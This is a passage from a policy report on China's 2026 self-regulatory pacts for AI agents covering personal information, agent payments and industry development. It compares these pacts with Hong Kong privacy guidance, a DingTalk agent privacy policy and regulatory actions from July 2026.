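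The commentary puts much of the blame on the platforms and objects to their acting as mere "technical landlords" while profiting from the developers they host. It recommends faster handling of complaints and automatic alerts when a mini-program uses sensitive permissions too often. Article 58 of the PIPL already requires the largest platforms to set privacy rules for the businesses they host and to stop serving those that seriously break the law. The pact would add to these duties if it committed platforms to regular testing, but TechNode doesn't mention any such commitment.

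The two pacts overlap when an agent works through mini-programs, as the prototype Tencent tested inside WeChat does. If that agent ordered the dinner from the restaurant's own mini-program, the July pact would apply to the agent and the second pact to Tencent as the platform. The restaurant or its software developer would receive Chen's address and allergy information but would probably have signed neither pact. The protection of Chen's data would then depend on how closely Tencent checks the mini-programs it hosts. Tencent would also have to decide how much of the order its agent should fill in when Tencent may not know the developer's record.

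### Does the pact fill a gap?

雷峰网 writes that the pact has filled a gap in specialised rules for agents and responds to the call for safe and controllable AI in China's five-year plan for 2026–2030. 凤凰网科技 writes only that the pact aims to fill the gap. Neither attributes the claim to a named person, so it could have come from the society or from a company's publicity.

The claim is wrong about agents in general. The China Software Industry Association's voluntary standard on agents' behaviour, in effect since October 2025, covered users' habits and sensitive actions. The Implementation Opinions followed in May 2026, and the seven standards on connecting agents in June. The TC260 guideline on deploying and using agents came out on 1 July, a week before the conference opened. Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data later based a checklist on the guideline. One item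 is for organisations to explain in their privacy statements how their agents handle personal data, though the commissioner may have added it.

The July pact appears to be the first Chinese document devoted to personal information in agents that companies publicly signed. The Opinions cover the whole agent industry, the June standards cover compatibility, and the TC260 guideline covers security. The software association's standard comes closest, but it is a technical document that a company can follow without saying so publicly. Whether the pact adds anything of substance depends on its text. A general promise of risk controls would add little to signatories' existing obligations under the PIPL.

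The legal uncertainties remained after the launch. On 21 July, Caixin's *智能体挑战个人信息保护 各方热议法律边界* (2026) reported continuing debate over how the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law, and the laws on monopolies and unfair competition apply to agents. Signatories could agree to ask for fresh consent whenever an agent seeks a new kind of data, and a regulator might treat that as good practice. But the signatories could not settle whether the statute requires it, or who may consent on Chen's behalf.

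## After the pact, July to December 2026: further agreements and evidence of compliance

About six weeks after the Internet Society of China released the July pact, the payment industry adopted a more detailed agreement on agents that spend money. A pact on agents in general followed in November. There is much less evidence on whether companies changed how their agents handle personal data.

### The payment pact of 24 August

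The Payment & Clearing Association of China wrote its Self-Regulatory Pact on Agent Payment Applications (《智能体支付应用自律公约》) with its members, under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. This pact is the country's first set of industry guidelines for payments by AI agents, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). It took effect the day it was published.

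Alipay's chairman, Han Xinyi, told an industry forum that the company had handled more than 300 million AI payments by the end of June, according to 吴's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026). That month WeChat Pay introduced an "AI card", which works like a separate small purse for an AI agent, with capped amounts and a limited range of uses. A person generally still had to give final approval for each payment.

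Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, told the same forum that the industry's rules and dispute procedures assume a human makes that final decision. He warned against blindly giving agents power over transactions, because their output is partly random and their reasoning is hard to inspect. For example, if an agent misunderstands its user and orders dinner twice, the payment company receives a valid instruction from her account for an order she never approved. Rules written for human customers do not settle who should pay for it.

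Some members had started trials and asked the association for common rules, according to 张's *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (2026). The pact applies to every member that offers agent payments, whether it manages accounts, processes transactions or clears them. Only licensed institutions may carry out these core steps.

#### Checking the agent and limiting what it can spend

Banks and payment companies already must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". The pact calls for them to explore a similar check for AI agents, called "know your agent". A member would look at where an agent's model comes from, how the agent identifies itself, what permissions it has, which interfaces it calls and how it behaves, then classify it as high, medium or low risk.

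Payment companies could verify the identity codes in the June standards, but not for agents that tap through the screen, as Doubao's did.

Members must also sign an authorisation agreement with the user that limits what the agent may do and states who is responsible for what. They must strictly verify her identity and intention to pay. For the dinner order, the agreement might let the agent spend up to 100 yuan at restaurants she has used before. It would not necessarily cover whether the agent may read her chats to find Chen's address, because the reported terms concern the payment, not the steps before it.

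Transaction limits are the simplest safeguard. If an agent can spend at most 100 yuan a day, the user can lose no more than that in a day, and the company can refund it. Personal data has no equivalent limit, because once an agent has sent details of Chen's allergy to the wrong company, nobody can cap the harm or take the information back.

#### Keeping evidence

The pact also asks members to explore keeping tamper-proof records of the main steps in a payment: the user's authorisation, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk controls. In the double-order case, such records could show whether the user asked for two dinners or the agent made a mistake. They could also help someone whose data leaked to prove which company had passed it on, which is otherwise difficult.

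But the records are a new store of personal data, and a record of the model's decision might include the messages the agent read before it chose a restaurant. Keeping the records unaltered also conflicts with the duty to delete data once it has served its purpose. A company could reduce the conflict by recording the amount, the recipient and the user's approval, but not the screenshots. The press accounts of the pact mention no such restriction.

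#### Reporting before launch

The association expects agent payments to develop in three stages, which 杜's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026) lists by name. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Stage | Example | Must the member report before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assists with a payment | It fills in the dinner order, and the user approves 86 yuan | No |
| The agent pays by itself under preset conditions | The user allows one dinner every Friday from the usual place, for under 100 yuan | Yes |
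| The agent pays by itself under general conditions | The user asks it to take care of her meals for the month | Yes |

Before offering either of the last two to the public, a member must report to the association and test whether the service works, is secure and meets ethical standards. The member must also have human support staff, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to reverse the launch. The pact does not list privacy as a separate test, though the security or ethics test could cover it. It separately asks members to manage data security.

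The Chinese term for this report, 报备, usually means a filing, not an application for approval. None of the Chinese news accounts describes a power to refuse a launch. Even so, the association learns about a risky product before customers use it, earlier than most privacy regulators do. Companies are also preparing for the later stages. According to 张, the online retailer JD.com recently disclosed a payment protocol with six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. It concentrates on the fourth and fifth levels, at which agents pay under human supervision or with a high degree of independence.

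#### What users can ask for

Under the principle that "whoever provides the payment service is responsible", the payment company is responsible for the security of the user's account, money and information. The user therefore doesn't have to work out whether the model supplier or the agent's developer made the mistake. The association's pact does not directly bind developers outside its membership, but members must manage the risks of working with them, and a payment company can cut off an agent it doesn't trust.

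The launch coverage reported that members must also handle complaints and make it easy to switch agent payments off. Members must also let users look up information about the service. 贺's *智能体支付应用自律公约出台 会员单位不得限制用户选择* (2026) adds that they must keep human service and other ways of paying. This matters for privacy because users can refuse to give an agent their data only if they can still pay without the agent.

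The pact forbids members to restrict users' choice through exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies. If a payment company rejects a rival's agent as high-risk, it could be hard to tell whether the company is protecting its users or its own agent, as in WeChat's dispute with Doubao. The risk groups would be more convincing if members published their criteria.

#### The central bank's part

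The association describes its approach as "soft" self-regulation, and the news accounts mention no penalties. Members still have strong reasons to comply, because the central bank guided the pact's drafting and supervises the payment business. The American nuclear regulator plays a similar role behind that industry's association.

The three stages also fit the central bank's general policy. In a speech on 18 September, reported in 金融时报's *央行副行长陆磊最新发声* (2026), Lu set out a sequence for AI in finance, with peripheral uses before core ones, assistance before collaboration, and internal uses before external ones. He also described an "asymmetric understanding" in which AI can learn how people behave but people cannot see how it reaches its decisions.

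The central bank also has industrial aims. Card networks, payment companies and technology firms in China and abroad had released more than ten protocols for agent payments within a year. According to 丁's *央行陆磊讲述智能体支付的四个“时代之问” 坚持规则和标准先行* (2026), Lu regarded some incompatibility as normal at an early stage but warned that it could create new barriers and weaken China's influence over the technology. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reports that the bank wants unified rules and standards to reduce risk and prevent fragmentation. A common protocol could help privacy if it limited the data sent with each payment, but it could also make a user's purchases easier to link across services.

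### The Wuzhen pact of 4 November

The Self-Regulatory Pact on the Development of Agents (《智能体发展自律公约》) was released at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. CAICT drafted it with technology companies (20 organisations in all), and the China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work. The federation answers to the CAC and CAICT answers to the industry ministry, so bodies from both sides of China's internet administration worked on the pact.

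The pact has eight measures. The wording in the table comes from 崔 and from 每经网's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026).

| Measure | What the companies promise, where the press gives details |
|---|---|
| 1. Trust | Heading only |
| 2. Infrastructure for connecting agents | Develop technology and standards for registering agents, describing their abilities, and finding and connecting them |
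| 3. Interoperability | Open up functions and adapt interfaces through negotiation between equals, while respecting intellectual property |
| 4. Security | Assess risks in advance, monitor agents, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong |
| 5. Governance | Build rules into agents, test their compliance, and resist their use for exploitative algorithms and illegal trades |
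| 6. Users' rights | Heading only |
| 7. Use across industries | Make simple tools for building agents, and develop agents for real workplaces |
| 8. Sharing the technology | Support open source, training and international standards, and serve users in more countries |

Most of the measures aim to help the industry grow. The sixth, on users' rights, is the most important for people like the user and Chen, but its content is unclear. It could require companies to tell users what an agent is doing and let them make the final decision, as the Implementation Opinions propose, or it could repeat existing consumer law.

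#### Security and privacy

The fourth measure aims to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or behaving uncontrollably. Companies also promise to "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. This is worth doing because some plug-ins for OpenClaw, the subject of warnings in March, were malware.

The companies also plan to share information about risks and respond to them together. If Tencent found a plug-in that copied users' address books, for example, it could warn Alibaba and Huawei before their users installed it. This is a good use of an industry agreement because a company cannot easily do it alone.

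Like the AI safety commitments of December 2024, however, this measure addresses privacy mostly by protecting against leaks and misuse. It sets no limit on what an agent may collect in normal operation. The second and third measures may increase the amount of data in circulation, because agents that connect more easily can pass a request through more companies.

Several people interviewed by 崔 described stricter controls. Paul El Khoury, a cybersecurity executive at Siemens, wanted an agent to have a verified identity, a clear task purpose, defined permissions, and a person or organisation responsible for it. He also wanted closer human supervision of riskier tasks. Wu Hequan, the engineer and former Internet Society president, proposed checks before an agent acts, an audit while it works, and a way to trace its actions afterwards. These were personal recommendations, not necessarily commitments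 by the companies.

Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun described the company's practices in similar terms. Zhu said Tencent logs its agents' data access, tool use and actions, automatically blocks high-risk operations, and supports "confidential computing" for sensitive tasks, which keeps data protected while a server processes it. These safeguards would be useful for the dinner order, but Zhu did not offer outside evidence that Tencent's consumer agents use all of them.

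CAICT's deputy head, Ao Li, said connections between agents from different companies were still in technical trials. Much of the pact therefore prepares for a future market. Agents that read other people's messages from a phone screen already exist, but the reported terms do not specifically address them.

#### Its connection to government policy

The drafters presented the pact as a way to carry out the Implementation Opinions' call for industry self-discipline. It matches the Opinions more closely than the July pact does. At least three of the four subjects that the Opinions list for self-regulation appear in the reported wording: compliant functions, algorithm governance and intellectual property.

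The pact's language also follows an international proposal that the CAC and other organisations made at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The proposal's title refers to "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability", and the Wuzhen forum that released the November pact used the same three terms. The proposal is not binding either. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* summarises the proposal's calls for common ways to identify and connect agents, safeguards throughout their design and use, and clearer rules on moving data across borders.

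Government support does not make the Wuzhen pact enforceable. A commentary that DoNews reposted suggests judging the pact by whether users know what they have authorised, whether agents keep records of important steps, and whether companies can find a fault and stop the agent. These are sensible tests, but users can check only the first themselves. The other two require access to the company's systems, which the founders' general promise to accept public oversight does not appear to include.

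### How the three pacts compare

| | July pact | Payment pact | Wuzhen pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Personal information in agents | Payments by agents | Trust, connections and growth in the agent industry |
| Organiser | Internet Society of China | Payment & Clearing Association of China | China Federation of Internet Societies |
| Who it covers | 31 first signatories | Association members that offer agent payments | 20 founding organisations, with others invited to join |
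| Most specific reported duty | Risk controls for collecting, storing and processing data | A report to the association before agents start payments by themselves | Monitoring agents and cutting them off when something goes wrong |
| Reported checks | None | Reports and tests before launch; a complaints process | General oversight by industry bodies and the public |
| Reported penalties | None | None | None |

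The payment pact is much more specific than the other two. A company can tell whether it has signed an authorisation agreement, set a transaction limit or reported a new service. The pact's requirements for knowing the agent, sorting agents by risk and keeping evidence are looser, because members only have to "explore" them. The known terms of the July and Wuzhen pacts mostly set a goal and let the company decide how much to do towards it.

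The payment pact also has the widest reach within its industry. Members cannot avoid it by declining to sign, which makes it harder for companies to leave the costly work to others. But compulsory membership did not make the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme effective. The association will need to check the reports it receives, and it has not said publicly whether it will publish any of them.

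At least four of the six known July signatories also helped found the Wuzhen pact: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Volcengine. 快科技 lists Douyin but not Volcengine, while 每经网 names Volcengine, so two ByteDance businesses took part. The other two known signatories, Meituan and Lianshang, are not among the 19 founders named across the reports, though one of them could be the twentieth.

The payment pact probably adds to the overlap. The heads of Alipay and of Tencent's payment company both spoke at the forum where Lu discussed it, though that does not prove their companies joined the pact. Tencent may have promised to control its agents under three different pacts. There may also be other pacts. In May, Zhang's newspaper ran a headline about the release of one on network and data security for agents in the cloud.

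Overlapping pacts could reinforce one another, since the same log might be used in both a payment dispute and a privacy audit. But the protection for users is uneven. A user whose agent overpays for dinner can complain to the payment company under the August pact. If the agent pays the right amount but uploads her whole chat list, that complaints process may not apply, and the launch reports mention no such process in the July pact. She would have to complain to the company or a regulator under the PIPL.

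### More detailed advice from Hong Kong

Besides its security checklist, the August guidance from Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD, 2026) makes nine specific recommendations, based on the territory's own privacy ordinance, for organisations that use agents. Five also apply to individuals.

The regulator says organisations should not collect personal data just because an agent might find it useful later, and should limit which files and systems the agent can use for each purpose. They should also set maximum periods for keeping conversation histories, temporary copies and long-term memory, then erase what they no longer need. Although the guidance does not suggest how long these periods should be, it addresses the note about Chen's allergy more directly than any reported term of the July pact.

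The PCPD also warns of "function creep", in which an agent combines data from several sources and the organisation then uses it for something new. For example, an agent may collect delivery addresses to place orders, and its operator may later use them to train a model. Organisations need the person's consent for a new purpose. They should also decide in advance when a human must supervise the agent.

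If an agent's decisions could significantly affect someone, a person should keep final control. The regulator's examples include sending personal data to third parties and permanently deleting it. Requiring this for every restaurant order would be excessive, but it makes sense for unusual transfers, such as sending a medical file to an insurer.

Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. If one agent wrongly records that Chen has diabetes, several others may copy the error before he learns of it. The PCPD therefore recommends choosing systems that let people find and correct their data, and keeping logs of which data an agent accessed. Organisations would need to protect those logs and eventually delete them, as with the payment pact's evidence records.

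### What companies' privacy policies can show

The most direct way to look for a change would be to compare the privacy policies of signatories' agents from before and after July. The research for this report covered only a pre-July policy for one Alibaba agent, not later versions or the policies of other signatories' agents.

Wukong, an agent on Alibaba's workplace platform DingTalk, can use a browser, work with local files and fill in forms. DingTalk's *Wukong Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect on 23 March, more than three months before the pact. A Singapore company issued the policy, so the terms for users in mainland China may differ, and it is unclear whether the pact Alibaba signed in July covers this service.

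When Wukong operates a browser or fills in a form, it may process any personal data "visible or available in the relevant environment" to carry out the task. This accurately describes how such agents work, but the permission is very broad.

**Training.** DingTalk may use content that users submit or generate to improve its services and related technologies, subject to users' settings, its contracts and the law. The clause does not specify whether "improve" includes training models. For research and product development, the company typically removes identifying details or combines the data where appropriate. ByteDance's promise not to train on Doubao phone users' sensitive data was clearer.

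**Memory.** The policy's schedule of retention periods has no separate entry for an agent's long-term memory. DingTalk keeps user content for as long as it needs to provide the service, and for some other purposes as long as is "reasonably necessary". A user could not tell from this when DingTalk would delete a note about a friend's diet. The Doubao phone's memory settings gave users more control.

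**Deletion.** Depending on where they live, users may ask DingTalk to delete their data, but it can refuse in some cases, such as when it cannot verify who is asking. DingTalk deletes, anonymises or de-identifies data it no longer needs. This is a weaker commitment than deletion, because de-identified data may still identify a person when combined with other information.

The policy also makes users responsible for having the necessary rights and consents when they give Wukong information about other people. For the dinner order, the user would have to ask Chen before letting the agent read his address and allergy. Few users would do that, and they often cannot know in advance which messages an agent will read.

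A revised policy would be more informative if it said how many days screenshots are kept, offered a separate switch for model training, or included specific protection for people who do not use the agent. Even then, a change after July would not show that the pact caused it, because new legal rules or a competitor's policy could have had the same effect. If companies that had not signed made similar changes, that would be a reason to look for another cause, although the pact might have influenced them too.

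Policies also describe what a company allows itself to do, which may differ from what its agent does. A researcher could run Tang and colleagues' published tests on versions of the same agent from before and after July and count how often each one filled in optional personal details. That would be better evidence than the wording of a policy, though model improvements could still explain any difference.

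### Enforcement and incidents since July

Research for this report has also not yet covered regulators' notices, court cases or incidents involving signatories' agents after the pact, or any reports on compliance with it, so the lack of examples here does not mean there were none. Some regulatory news from July helps show what else was influencing companies at the time.

The CAC's clean-up campaign, whose first results came out on 6 July, covered some agents along with other AI products, according to 植德律师事务所. The first phase focused on problems such as unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The second was to target false information, impersonation, harm to minors and similar abuses. Neither phase specifically prioritised agents that collect too much personal data, so the campaign's figures cannot be used to measure compliance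 with the July pact.

The interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. They forbid companies to collect or use personal information beyond the necessary scope and purpose. Companies also cannot reduce their responsibility by blaming a machine's "autonomous behaviour". Unlike the pact, the measures are binding, but they cover services that imitate human interaction and may not apply to an agent that only orders food.

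Doubao and Qwen were due to shut down some agent features on the same day, according to the TechNode headline from early July. In Chinese apps, the word for agent can also mean a chatbot with a character that users design. The shared date suggests the companies were responding to the new measures, although the headline alone does not prove it. The announcement came before the news of the pact, so the shutdowns would be poor evidence that the pact had any effect.

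Also on 15 July, the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed registration. One was the Doubao model for Nubia phones, and others came from Huawei, OPPO and Xiaomi, which later helped found the Wuzhen pact. Running a model on the phone can keep Chen's messages off a company's servers, but registration does not show how much of an agent's work happens on the phone.
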